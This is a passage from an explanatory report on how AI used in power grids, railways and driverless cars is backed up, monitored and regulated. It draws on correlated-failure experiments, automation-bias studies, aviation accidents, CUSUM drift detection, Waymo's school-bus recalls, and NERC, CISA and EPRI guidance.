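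A grid has no equally simple pattern to fall back on. For the hypothetical model that switches shunt reactors to lower the voltage, the backup could be a fixed rule at each substation that connects a reactor when the voltage is too high and disconnects it when the voltage is too low. Engineers understand such rules well, but the backup has to start from whatever state the AI leaves the grid in. If the AI has already connected every reactor and the voltage then rises, the backup has no more reactors to connect.

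The monitor therefore has to protect the backup's resources as well as the current voltage. For example, it might stop the AI from using the last two reactors in a region. Hobbs and colleagues call this property viability, meaning that an action must not remove safe options the system will need later. Keeping reactors in reserve costs money and makes the AI less useful, but without them the backup may fail in the emergencies it is meant for.

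### Programs that fail together

The savings in testing depend on the AI and the monitor failing independently, and having separate teams write them may not ensure this. The best-known experiment on the question, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), found that separately written programs did not fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote their own version of a program that read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

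Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, including two inputs on which eight failed. If the failures had been independent, there would have been about 126 such cases, based on the published statistics.

The students hadn't copied from one another, but they found the same parts of the problem hard. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not with the program's limited precision. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a straight line. The UK air traffic backup ran the same software as the main system, but the students' programs had mistakes in common even though they were written separately.

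Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped develop this method of writing several versions, and some of his former students disputed the result. They argued that the programmers had worked too casually, that the testing was inadequate and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were more reliable than those in the critics' experiments for which failure rates were available. They also pointed out that the critics had counted identical faults without testing whether failures were independent. A NASA-led study tested 20 programs for independence on 921,000 inputs and also found that their failures weren't independent.

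Voting between versions can be useful, as the critics said, and Knight and Leveson never denied it. In their experiment, single versions failed on average 7 times in 10,000 inputs, while groups of three that voted failed 4 times in 100,000. If the versions had failed independently, the groups' failure rate would have been about one in a million, calculated from the published failure counts. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the groups' failure rate by a factor of about 40.

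The experiment used students, one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, so it can't show how strongly failures overlap in a power plant's software. Two studies from 2026 show that failures also overlap in programs written by AI. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding tools from several companies. The 48 versions that passed the first tests had 429 joint failures, compared with about 115 expected. Having three versions vote still cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131, and about two-thirds of the possible groups of three never failed.

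Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve language models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, or 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When the same model wrote all the versions, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. A developer who uses one AI tool to write both a controller and its monitor should therefore expect them to share some faults.

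A monitor has an advantage over the programs in these experiments because it doesn't need to solve the same problem as the AI. The train's monitor only calculates a stopping distance, so it can't make the AI's mistake in recognising a red signal. But the two may still rely on the same sensor, map or incorrect assumption about the brakes. Having separate teams build them doesn't guarantee independence, so engineers have to find and remove whatever they share.

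Comparing two programs works best when the system can respond safely to a disagreement. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system near Gothenburg that turned signals red if its two programs disagreed. On the Airbus A310, a disagreement disconnected the control of the slats and flaps, and the crew could continue the flight and land without it. In both cases, the comparison can't detect a mistake that both programs make in the same way.

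### Are people an independent check?

A human operator differs far more from an AI system than a second program does, and might notice smoke, a colleague's worried voice or a forecast that makes no sense. But operators often monitor the plant only through the same sensors and screens as the AI, and the AI's advice can influence what they look for.

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave professional airline pilots in a simulator a false message that an engine was on fire, while the other engine readings were normal. All 21 pilots who received the message shut the engine down, although pilots said in a questionnaire that such a message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire. A year later, in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, the same group had 80 students monitor a simulated flight. Students without an automated aid responded correctly to 97% of a set of important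 events, compared with 59% for students whose aid usually worked but failed to announce these events.

Professionals make similar mistakes with what they believe is AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays alongside suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, so experience alone evidently isn't enough protection. Grid staff have different training and more time for some decisions, so the exact figures may not apply to them.

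Adding a person doesn't always improve decisions, even on average. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. These are averages over ordinary tasks, though, and a supervisor who slightly reduces average accuracy could still be worth having if they prevent one disaster.

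Supervisors may also lose the skills they need. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people with the most difficult situations while taking away their daily practice. The evidence is mixed. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their manual control was mostly intact, even if they rarely practised. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument.

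The clearest warning that AI may erode people's skills comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI, some before their clinics introduced an AI aid and some after the doctors had got used to it. The doctors found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% after. The study wasn't a randomised experiment, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

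### How long a takeover takes

People also need time to understand a situation before they can act. In Eriksson and Stanton's simulator study, *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control when prompted by the car. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 57 metres in the shorter time and 771 metres in the longer one. Nothing dangerous was happening, so some drivers probably took their time. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) compared 129 studies and found that people took over sooner in urgent situations and later if they were holding a device such as a phone.

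After taking hold of the wheel or brake, a person still has to choose the right action. If a supervisor who took 10 seconds to respond replaced the train's automatic monitor, which takes 2, the train would need 1,543 metres to stop instead of 1,223. The supervisor would also have to be watching, unlike the operator of the Uber car in Tempe.

Air France flight 447 shows how badly a sudden handover to human operators can go, even when the machine is still easy to control. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked its airspeed sensors. Without reliable airspeed data, the autopilot disconnected, as designed. Less than four and a half minutes later, the aircraft hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

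The French investigation agency, BEA, published its final report in 2012. The airspeed readings were wrong for about a minute at most, and the aircraft would have been safe if the crew had roughly kept its attitude and engine power. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to almost 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for nearly a minute, but neither co-pilot identified the stall. The captain had been resting and returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected.

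The warning system added to the confusion because it treated the wing-angle readings as invalid when the measured speed was very low, so the stall warning stopped while the aircraft was deeply stalled. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. BEA also found that the co-pilots had never trained for unreliable airspeed or manual flying at high altitude.

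In Simplex terms, the aircraft was in a recoverable state when the autopilot disconnected, but only for a crew that knew how to fly it in those conditions. Whether a state is recoverable depends on the backup's abilities as well as on the machine. An AI grid controller could create the same problem by handing over to staff who haven't balanced the grid by hand for two years, even if its designers would consider the handover early.

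### When human oversight works

Air France 447 isn't typical of what happens when pilots take over. BEA examined 13 earlier cases in which similar Airbus aircraft lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise, and the crews kept control in all of them. The best argument for human oversight is that people can respond sensibly to situations that no engineer specified. The evening before the Lion Air 737 MAX crashed, a different crew saved the same aircraft even though their manual didn't cover MCAS.

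In another example, an engine on Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380, burst soon after take-off from Singapore in November 2010. Fragments damaged the wing, fuel tanks and wiring. The pilots spent about 50 minutes working through the aircraft's warning messages. Some included instructions to move fuel between tanks, which the pilots chose not to follow because they suspected damage to the fuel system. They landed safely with all 469 people on board.

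That crew had advantages that many people supervising AI won't have. The aircraft could stay in the air while they worked, and five pilots happened to be in the cockpit. They could look at the wing through a window instead of relying only on the computer's messages, and they had the authority to ignore its instructions. A reviewer who checks the next day's planned outages at CAISO, the Californian grid operator, also has time and can look up other records. But a control-room operator who has 30 seconds to accept or reject an AI's switching plan has little chance of making an independent judgement.

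Remote supervision makes several of these conditions harder to meet. A remote assistant sees only what the vehicle's cameras send, and one assistant gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about a stopped school bus. A company that expects one person to supervise 20 vehicles also risks a backlog like Waymo's during the San Francisco power cut.

Operators also need to practice handling the AI's failures. Casner and colleagues (2013) found that 18 airline pilots responded promptly to emergencies presented as they had been in training, but more slowly and less consistently when the same emergencies came as a surprise. Grid operators could prepare for surprise failures by working some shifts without the AI, and any errors planted in their simulator exercises should be unannounced.

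In process plants such as refineries, engineers commonly assume that an operator with a clear alarm, a written response and enough time will still fail about one time in ten. At that rate, an operator supervising an AI that makes a dangerous mistake once in 100 hours would reduce the rate of dangerous failures to one in 1,000 hours. Even the least strict safety integrity level allows no more than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, so a plant with this AI would also need an automatic protection system.

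## What has to be monitored once the system is in service?

An automatic protection system can stop a dangerous command, but it doesn't show whether the AI is issuing them more often. Operators can learn that only by monitoring the AI in service, and they should decide in advance how to respond when a measurement looks bad. The mildest response is a review, in which engineers investigate while the system keeps running. A restriction narrows the conditions in which the AI may act, a rollback restores the previous version, and a shutdown takes the AI out of use.

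### Five things to watch

The table applies this to the hypothetical model that connects shunt reactors to lower a grid's voltage.

| What to watch | Example of a measure | Delay | What an alarm should trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of voltage readings that are missing, frozen or outside the range in the training data | Seconds to minutes | Restriction: a fixed rule takes over at the affected substations |
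| Outputs and confidence | Switching operations per hour, and how often the model disagrees with the fixed rule | Hours to days | Review, or rollback if the change began with an update |
| Equipment | Time between a command and confirmation that the reactor has switched | Seconds | Shutdown of the model at that substation |
| Operators | Share of planted errors they catch, and time spent on each recommendation | Weeks to months | Review of training and workload, with fewer decisions per person in the meantime |
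| Outcomes | Minutes outside the voltage limits, and near misses per 1,000 decisions | Days to years | Rollback or shutdown |

The measures available quickly are only indirect signs of whether a model is working well. For example, operators can detect a frozen voltage reading within seconds, but it may not lead to a bad decision. Blackouts are clear evidence of failure, but they come too late to serve as a warning. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, notes that engineers often don't have the correct answers to check a model against while it is running, so they track shifts in its inputs and outputs instead. Operators can compare a demand forecast with real demand within hours or days, but they may have to wait years to find out whether a model predicted a transformer failure correctly. If a crew replaces the transformer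 because of the prediction, nobody learns whether it would have failed.

Once the correct answers are known, engineers can also check the model's confidence. Of 1,000 decisions made with 90% confidence, about 900 should be right, and chance alone would rarely bring the number below 880. If only 850 are right, the model is overconfident, and engineers shouldn't use its confidence to decide when to call a person.

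Equipment checks should cover the whole path from the sensor to the screen. FirstEnergy's alarm program froze in 2003. Automatically sending a dummy alarm every minute and checking that it reached the operators' screens would have exposed the failure almost immediately.

Rolling back to the previous version makes sense mainly when the trouble began with an update. If the grid has changed, the previous version will probably be just as wrong. Shutting the system down is safe only if staff or a simpler controller can take over.

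### Detecting drift in forecast errors

An alarm on single large errors is bad at finding drift, because each day's error can look ordinary. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running total of errors in one direction:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + e_t - k)$$

Here *e* is the error on day *t* (actual demand minus forecast), *k* is an allowance for ordinary error, and the total *S* starts at zero. The test raises an alarm when *S* passes a threshold *h*. Because the total can't fall below zero, a run of low errors can't mask high errors that come later.

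In a hypothetical example, a forecast of daily peak demand has errors that average zero, with a standard deviation of 200 MW. Engineers want to detect a lasting shift of 200 MW. They set *k* to half of that, 100 MW, and *h* to 800 MW. On day 4, a data centre that the model doesn't account for starts to draw 200 MW.

| Day | Error (MW) | Running total (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −150 | 0 |
| 2 | +180 | 80 |
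| 3 | −40 | 0 |
| 4 | +260 | 160 |
| 5 | +90 | 150 |
| 6 | +380 | 430 |
| 7 | +210 | 540 |
| 8 | +150 | 590 |
| 9 | +330 | 820: alarm |

The largest error is less than two standard deviations, so an alarm set at three would not have gone off. The CUSUM test detects the shift on its sixth day.

A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real shift. The averages below are standard results for errors that are independent and follow a bell curve.

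| Threshold | Time between false alarms | Delay for a 200 MW shift | Delay for a 100 MW shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 MW | 335 days | 8 days | 27 days |
| 1,000 MW | 930 days | 10 days | 38 days |

False alarms would be more common than in the table because real errors aren't independent. A heatwave, for example, can push demand above the forecast for a week. Adding a second total for demand below the forecast would double the number of false alarms. An operator that ran 500 one-sided tests at the lower threshold would get about three false alarms every two days, and staff who get that many may stop investigating them.

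An alarm on this forecast should lead to a review first, with some extra reserve generation in the meantime. Retraining the model automatically would be risky because, if a faulty meter were the cause, the model would learn the fault. Engineers shouldn't keep recalculating the "normal" error from the latest month, since a slow enough drift would then never trigger an alarm.

### When the input looks normal

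Other monitors are designed to detect inputs unlike anything in the training data. They usually score each input by its distance from the training examples or by how uncertain the model's output is. Researchers rate a detector by the chance that it scores a random unfamiliar input higher than a random familiar one, so guessing gets 50%. In the 2023 version of OpenOOD, a public benchmark, common detectors achieved roughly 75–80% when the unfamiliar photographs resembled the training categories. The best achieved about 95% when the photographs were clearly different. A half-covered railway signal is closer to the photographs that resembled the training categories, which were harder to detect, but results on everyday photographs may not apply to railways, and newer detectors may do better.

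Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of those but also flags 5% of familiar images. In a million images, it would flag 95 unfamiliar ones and about 50,000 familiar ones. If a train braked at every flag, it would hardly move, so a single flag can justify little more than saving the image for review.

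Such detectors don't catch wrong answers to familiar inputs. Naveed and colleagues distinguish *data drift*, in which the inputs change, from *concept drift*, in which the relationship between the inputs and the right answer changes. When households install solar panels, the grid has to supply less power, but the temperature, hour and weekday look the same as in the training data, so the change shows up only in the forecast errors.

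An update can have the same effect, because it changes how the software responds to the same inputs. For example, after an update, Waymo's robotaxis began to drive past school buses that they had already stopped for.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus, then drove around its front and past its other side while students were getting off. A local television station broadcast video of the incident.

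The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation on 17 October because of the media coverage. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the NHTSA document which opened the investigation, lists no reports from the manufacturer. NHTSA considered similar earlier incidents highly likely, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. Waymo replied that the lights and stop sign had not been visible from the car's angle and that the car had kept a safe distance from the children. It had already made improvements and planned more, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*.

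Waymo later explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had features to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that they were in its way and drove on to clear the road. The feature that made them drive on had not caused this behaviour until the predictions changed.

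Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while analysing a rise in how often cars passed school buses. A safety committee decided on 30 October to fix it outside the normal release schedule, and Waymo installed the update in stages between 5 and 17 November.

On 5 November, Waymo told the school district in Austin, Texas, that updates were in place. Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem* reports that in a letter of 20 November, the district said it had recorded five more violations since then and was seeing an average of 1.5 a week. Some of those cars may still have had the old software, so the five violations are only weak evidence that the updates didn't work. The district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it had solved the problem, but Waymo refused.

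Waymo announced a recall on 5 December and filed it five days later. All 3,067 vehicles covered already had the update, so the recall did not change how they drove. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations and no collisions to the fault. The company said its updates had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* (2025).

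But the Austin district's total reached 24 violations by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, and at least four came after the update.

One of them, on 12 January 2026, had a different cause. NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin. The car sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", although the bus's lights were flashing and both stop arms were out, and the car then drove past. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did. Nobody was hurt.

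The car had made the right decision by itself, and one assistant's wrong answer reversed it. Waymo could require a second assistant to agree before a car passes a possible school bus, which would delay the car by a few seconds. It could also measure how often assistants are wrong by including recorded scenes in their work for which the right answers are already known.

The NTSB opened its investigation later that month. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes a statement by Waymo's chief safety officer, who said the cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week and performed better than human drivers. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports a further violation on 25 March.

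On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents known to the regulator happened after Waymo finished installing the recall update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026) reports that the company also said it would answer NHTSA's questions and supported further discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time.

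The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it, and a query is not a finding that it failed. The faulty release was widespread for about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, while the period since then includes about nine months of school. If there had been 20 incidents before and 25 after, for example, the monthly rate would have fallen from 10 to fewer than 3. Outsiders cannot do this calculation with the real numbers because NHTSA keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

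### Who found the violations

According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, the first known event was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on, and the company's field monitoring identified it without a citation. Engineers also noticed the rising rate of such events. They decided on a fix about five weeks after the first one, which is fairly quick for a fault that had injured nobody.

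But the public evidence came from outside the company. Austin installed cameras on all 519 of its school buses in 2024 to catch human drivers. These drivers now commit a little over 7,000 violations a year there, according to School Transportation News. The cameras also recorded violations by Waymo cars after the company had called its fix sufficient. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that the Los Angeles school district had no documented incidents. The cars may have performed better there, or their violations may have gone unrecorded.

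The cameras were valuable because they didn't depend on the software they were checking. If a car wrongly decides that a bus's lights are off, a search of its logs for "passed an active school bus" can miss the event. On 12 January the logs would also have contained the assistant's confirmation that the lights were off. Waymo can reduce this problem by having staff review video of every encounter with a school bus, whatever the car decided, but the reviewers could still make the same mistake as the assistant.

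The violations may also have had more than one cause. Blad reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, a count that starts three months before the release Waymo blames. Counting every passed bus would include violations from any cause, whereas a measure of one cause, such as how often cars drive on because they seem to be blocking a bus, could fall to zero while cars still passed buses for other reasons.

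Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers is hard to check without knowing how often cars encounter stopped school buses. Waymo's 24 violations in Austin are few compared with 7,000 by human drivers, but Waymo also has far fewer cars. On 3 December 2025, the regulator NHTSA asked Waymo how many stopped school buses each car had encountered and how the company had learned of each incident (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025).

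Waymo has accepted restrictions in other cases. After one of its cars drove into standing water, which could make it lose control, the company tightened its weather limits while it worked on a remedy, according to a recall letter from NHTSA (2026). In June 2026 it limited freeway driving because its software could drive cars into closed construction zones, according to NHTSA (2026). In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to suspend operations.

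The district had the better case for asking Waymo to stop driving during school hours, because the hours were known, the request was temporary and the possible harm was a child's death. Waymo could argue that human drivers would replace its cars during those hours and pass buses more often than its cars do. That would be a good reason to keep driving if the company had published rates to support it, but it had not.

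### How many clean encounters would be enough?

Suppose Waymo wanted to show that its cars pass no more than one stopped school bus in 100,000. It would need 300,000 encounters without a violation for 95% confidence, by the rule of three. Waymo says its cars have "thousands" of encounters a week. At 3,000 a week, the test would take 100 school weeks, or nearly three school years. One violation would raise the requirement to about 474,000 encounters.

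Showing that the fix had some effect is much easier. Austin alone recorded 1.5 violations a week, so if there were 3,000 encounters a week nationwide, the rate was at least one in 2,000. Two weeks without a violation would be good evidence that the rate had fallen.

These figures assume that someone detects every violation. If monitoring catches only half, Waymo needs 600,000 clean encounters instead of 300,000. If Waymo released a new version every six weeks, each would have only 18,000 encounters, enough at best to show a violation rate below one in 6,000.

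The same arithmetic applies to Waymo's statement about citations. The period from late March to early November 2026 included about 20 school weeks, or 60,000 encounters at the assumed rate. Having no citations in that period would support a violation rate below one in 20,000 only if every violation led to a citation, which is unlikely on buses without cameras.

### What incident reports miss

Companies that run driverless cars in the United States must report certain crashes to NHTSA. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries, the company told the regulator the same day and filed the required report five days later (NHTSA, 2026). Companies don't have to report a car under this rule if it passes a school bus without hitting anyone, which helps explain why NHTSA learned of these incidents from the media. The rule therefore gives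 the regulator good information about crashes but very little about the dangerous behaviour that precedes them.

Aviation collects more data on near misses. Pilots, controllers and mechanics have sent confidential reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally doesn't penalise someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days. Many airlines also search flight recorder data for events such as unstable approaches, so they don't rely on pilots to report them.

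People can report only what they notice and think relevant. The crew that saved the Lion Air 737 MAX the evening before its crash recorded some faults in the aircraft's log but left out the continuous stall warning and the fact that they had cut power to the tail motor. Indonesian investigators found that mechanics and the next crew therefore lacked this information. Voluntary reports also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many events go unreported.

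Whether a grid incident must be reported depends heavily on its size. In the western United States, companies must report a sudden loss of generation of 2,000 MW or more. The loss of solar generation during the Blue Cut fire was well below that threshold, although it exposed a widespread fault. NERC's voluntary programme for analysing events now covers inverter losses of 500 MW or more. But a size threshold would still miss a case where an AI tool recommended a dangerous switching operation and the operator rejected it, because no customer would lose power.

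For AI, a useful near-miss report would cover cases where a person rejected the system's recommendation or a protection system intervened, as well as accidents. It should record the software version, the inputs, the model's confidence and what the person did. In its December letter, NHTSA asked Waymo for the exact software version in each school-bus incident, which investigators need to compare behaviour before and after a fix. A company that reports more near misses may be looking harder for them, so regulators shouldn't rank companies by the number they report.

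### When an update needs fresh testing

Engineers can't choose tests based only on which part of the software changed. Waymo's August release changed predictions about other road users, and the failure appeared when an older feature used those predictions. An update should go through the full set of tests if it changes a learned model, its training data or any component whose output affects what the vehicle or plant does. A smaller set is enough if engineers can show that the change can't affect those actions, as with new colours in a passenger app.

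Some changes require new testing even if the software stays the same. A robotaxi service might enter a city with different school buses, or a grid operator might buy sensors that report voltage half a second later than the old ones. If a company doubles the number of cars per remote assistant, it should also retest the assistants.

Releasing an update to part of a fleet limits the harm from a fault but often won't reveal a rare one. If a tenth of Waymo's cars received a version that illegally passed one bus in 2,000, and the whole fleet had 3,000 bus encounters a week, the chance of seeing a violation would be about 14% in the first week and 78% within ten weeks. Replaying thousands of recorded encounters through the new version would be much faster, and each known failure should become a permanent test. NATS could have caught the check missing from its 2021 rewrite this way.

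The monitors also need recalibrating after a model update. If a new demand forecast's errors have a standard deviation of 100 MW instead of 200 MW, a CUSUM test with the old allowance and threshold will take too long to detect that the new model is getting worse.

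## How is AI for grids and power plants checked today?

Grid operators in North America must follow reliability rules whether a decision comes from a person, a conventional program or a neural network. Most documents specifically about AI only give advice. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, whose requirements for AI in electricity supply take effect in December 2027.

### What already binds grid operators

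NERC writes the reliability standards for the North American grid. In the United States they become mandatory once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, and penalties can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. No NERC standard sets requirements for AI that advises operators or controls equipment, but several would affect how a utility uses it.

Transmission operators must assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes. Under the TOP-010 standard, they must also set criteria for the quality of this analysis, show control-room staff whether it meets them, and respond when it doesn't. If an operator used a neural network for the assessment, these duties would still apply. But each operator chooses its own criteria, and the standard sets no minimum accuracy or maximum failure rate.

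TOP-010 also requires a monitor that warns operators when the alarm program fails. FirstEnergy had no such monitor in 2003. The monitor would work equally well for an alarm program that uses machine learning and freezes, but it wouldn't help if the program kept running and put the most urgent alarm at the bottom of the list.

The staff who direct the grid in real time must pass a NERC exam and keep their certificates current through further training. There is no such exam for an AI assistant that helps them. When operators' tasks change, their employer has six months to verify that they can do the new ones, so a utility that introduced an assistant might have to check its operators again.

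NERC's cybersecurity standards (CIP) require utilities to record the software on important control-centre computers and authorise each change. On the most critical systems, utilities must also test changes before installation, but only to confirm that security protections still work. A utility could retrain a model, confirm that its firewalls and passwords were unaffected, and comply without checking whether the model's forecasts had become worse. HSI's *AI in the Control Room* says the CIP standards were not written with self-learning or frequently updated AI in mind. This gap is real, although HSI sells training to utilities and has an interest in finding gaps.

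Companies must report large disturbances and any complete loss of monitoring or control that lasts 30 minutes or more at a staffed control centre. NERC's voluntary event analysis programme then looks for causes and publishes lessons for other companies. Poor advice from an AI assistant wouldn't count as a loss of monitoring, even if it continued for a month, because operators' monitoring screens would still work.

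NERC's latest drafts do mention AI, but as a user of electricity. In July 2026, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) ordered NERC to file standards for very large computing loads by the end of the year. NERC's (2026) draft definition of these loads covers sites for training and running AI, as well as cryptocurrency mines. The standards would address the effect of data centres on the grid, but would not apply to a neural network used in a control room.

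NERC's main publication on AI as a control-room tool is a November 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations. It treats AI as support for operators, who remain responsible for decisions. The paper is advisory, so a utility that ignored it would break a rule only if it also violated a standard.

### Guidance from nine agencies

The broadest advice on AI in operational technology is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published with eight other agencies in December 2025. The nine agencies come from seven countries, including Australia, Germany and the UK. The guidance is voluntary and doesn't override any existing legal duty.

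The agencies recommend the first part of the testing sequence that the hypothetical reactor model went through. They advise utilities to start with simple simulations on dedicated test equipment, where changes can be made quickly, and then move to more realistic set-ups, including hardware-in-the-loop, before continuing tests on the live system. They don't specify how many tests are enough or which result should stop a project.

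The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because of safety and delays. Problems can escalate before anyone notices, so if AI changes the control logic, engineers should add points where a person can step in. The agencies are firmest about large language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". CAISO's outage agents are consistent with this advice because people make the final decision. However, a reviewer who trusted a wrong summary could still approve an unsafe outage.

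Operators should also set thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or to people, for example when the AI's performance drops too far. Each operator has to choose its own thresholds. For the reactor model, a utility would need to run its own simulations to find how many voltage readings can be missing before control should return to the fixed rule.

The more specific advice on logs is for operators to list every AI component and everything that depends on it, then record each component's inputs and outputs with timestamps. The AI should have its own identity in the logs, separate from any person or ordinary machine. Otherwise an investigator might see that someone's account opened a breaker without knowing whether the person or the AI sent the command.

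The guidance also covers suppliers, because some control devices now come with AI built in. The agencies suggest contracts that require a vendor to disclose AI features, warn customers when it learns that the AI can give improper advice, and let the operator switch those features off. These terms could matter more than the testing advice for a small utility that buys its software and has nobody who can test a model.

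A fictional example in the document shows how easily an assessment can miss the main hazard. A company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, with few false alarms, and aims to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The only risk it lists from a wrong prediction is that crews might replace equipment too early. Missed failures could injure someone or leave the grid short of power, but the example sets no limit on them.

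The agencies advise operators to compare false alarms with the number of real faults, since even a good model's warnings can be mostly false when faults are rare. A company might accept frequent false alarms if an inspection is cheap, but not if each warning means taking a generator out of service for a week.

The agencies acknowledge that AI systems may not meet the rigorous safety standards that critical infrastructure requires, and that current international AI standards mostly suit office and business computing. The three standards they list deal only with cybersecurity, so a utility could follow all three and still have no evidence that its model was accurate enough to control voltage.

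### SAFERai.power and Cognito

Two American research organisations are trying to turn general advice into templates that utilities can fill in. The larger project is SAFERai.power, which EPRI (2026) launched in August with more than 25 founding members, including utilities, technology companies such as Microsoft and NVIDIA, the grid operators PJM and MISO, and NERC.

The central document described on EPRI's *SAFERai.power* page is a risk file for each important AI system. The file covers the system's purpose, data sources, limits and test results, who oversees it, and which changes should trigger a new assessment. For the reactor model, it would record the range of voltages in the training data, and buying slower sensors might trigger a new assessment.

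EPRI separates the vendor's evidence from the utility's. A vendor can show that its model works on a test grid, but only the utility can show that its own readings arrive in time, that its staff know how to override the model, and that the model has permission to operate only the right breakers. This would help in cases like the Hatch shutdown, where each computer worked but the engineer didn't know they were linked.

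The framework will also grade AI systems by how much they do on their own, from giving advice, through supervised action and "guarded autonomy", to autonomous use in exceptional cases. Safeguards become stricter when the AI is allowed to change settings or affects more of the grid. EPRI plans to develop test methods and run pilots in the first year, publish version 1.0 in months 13 to 18, and release the full toolkit in 2028. If the first month was August 2026, version 1.0 would appear between about August 2027 and January 2028.

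Members pay $15,000 to $40,000 a year, depending on their size, and each contributes about 80 hours of expert time. EPRI gives them all the same access to the work, so a large company can't buy extra influence. But many of the organisations writing the framework also sell or use the systems it will assess. This gives them the practical knowledge needed to write a useful framework, but also a reason to avoid demanding tests.

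EPRI plans to use a language model to help collect evidence and draft documents, while people keep authority over important decisions. The model could save small utilities a lot of paperwork, but it could also add a plausible but made-up test result. Each result in a risk file should therefore link to the original data.

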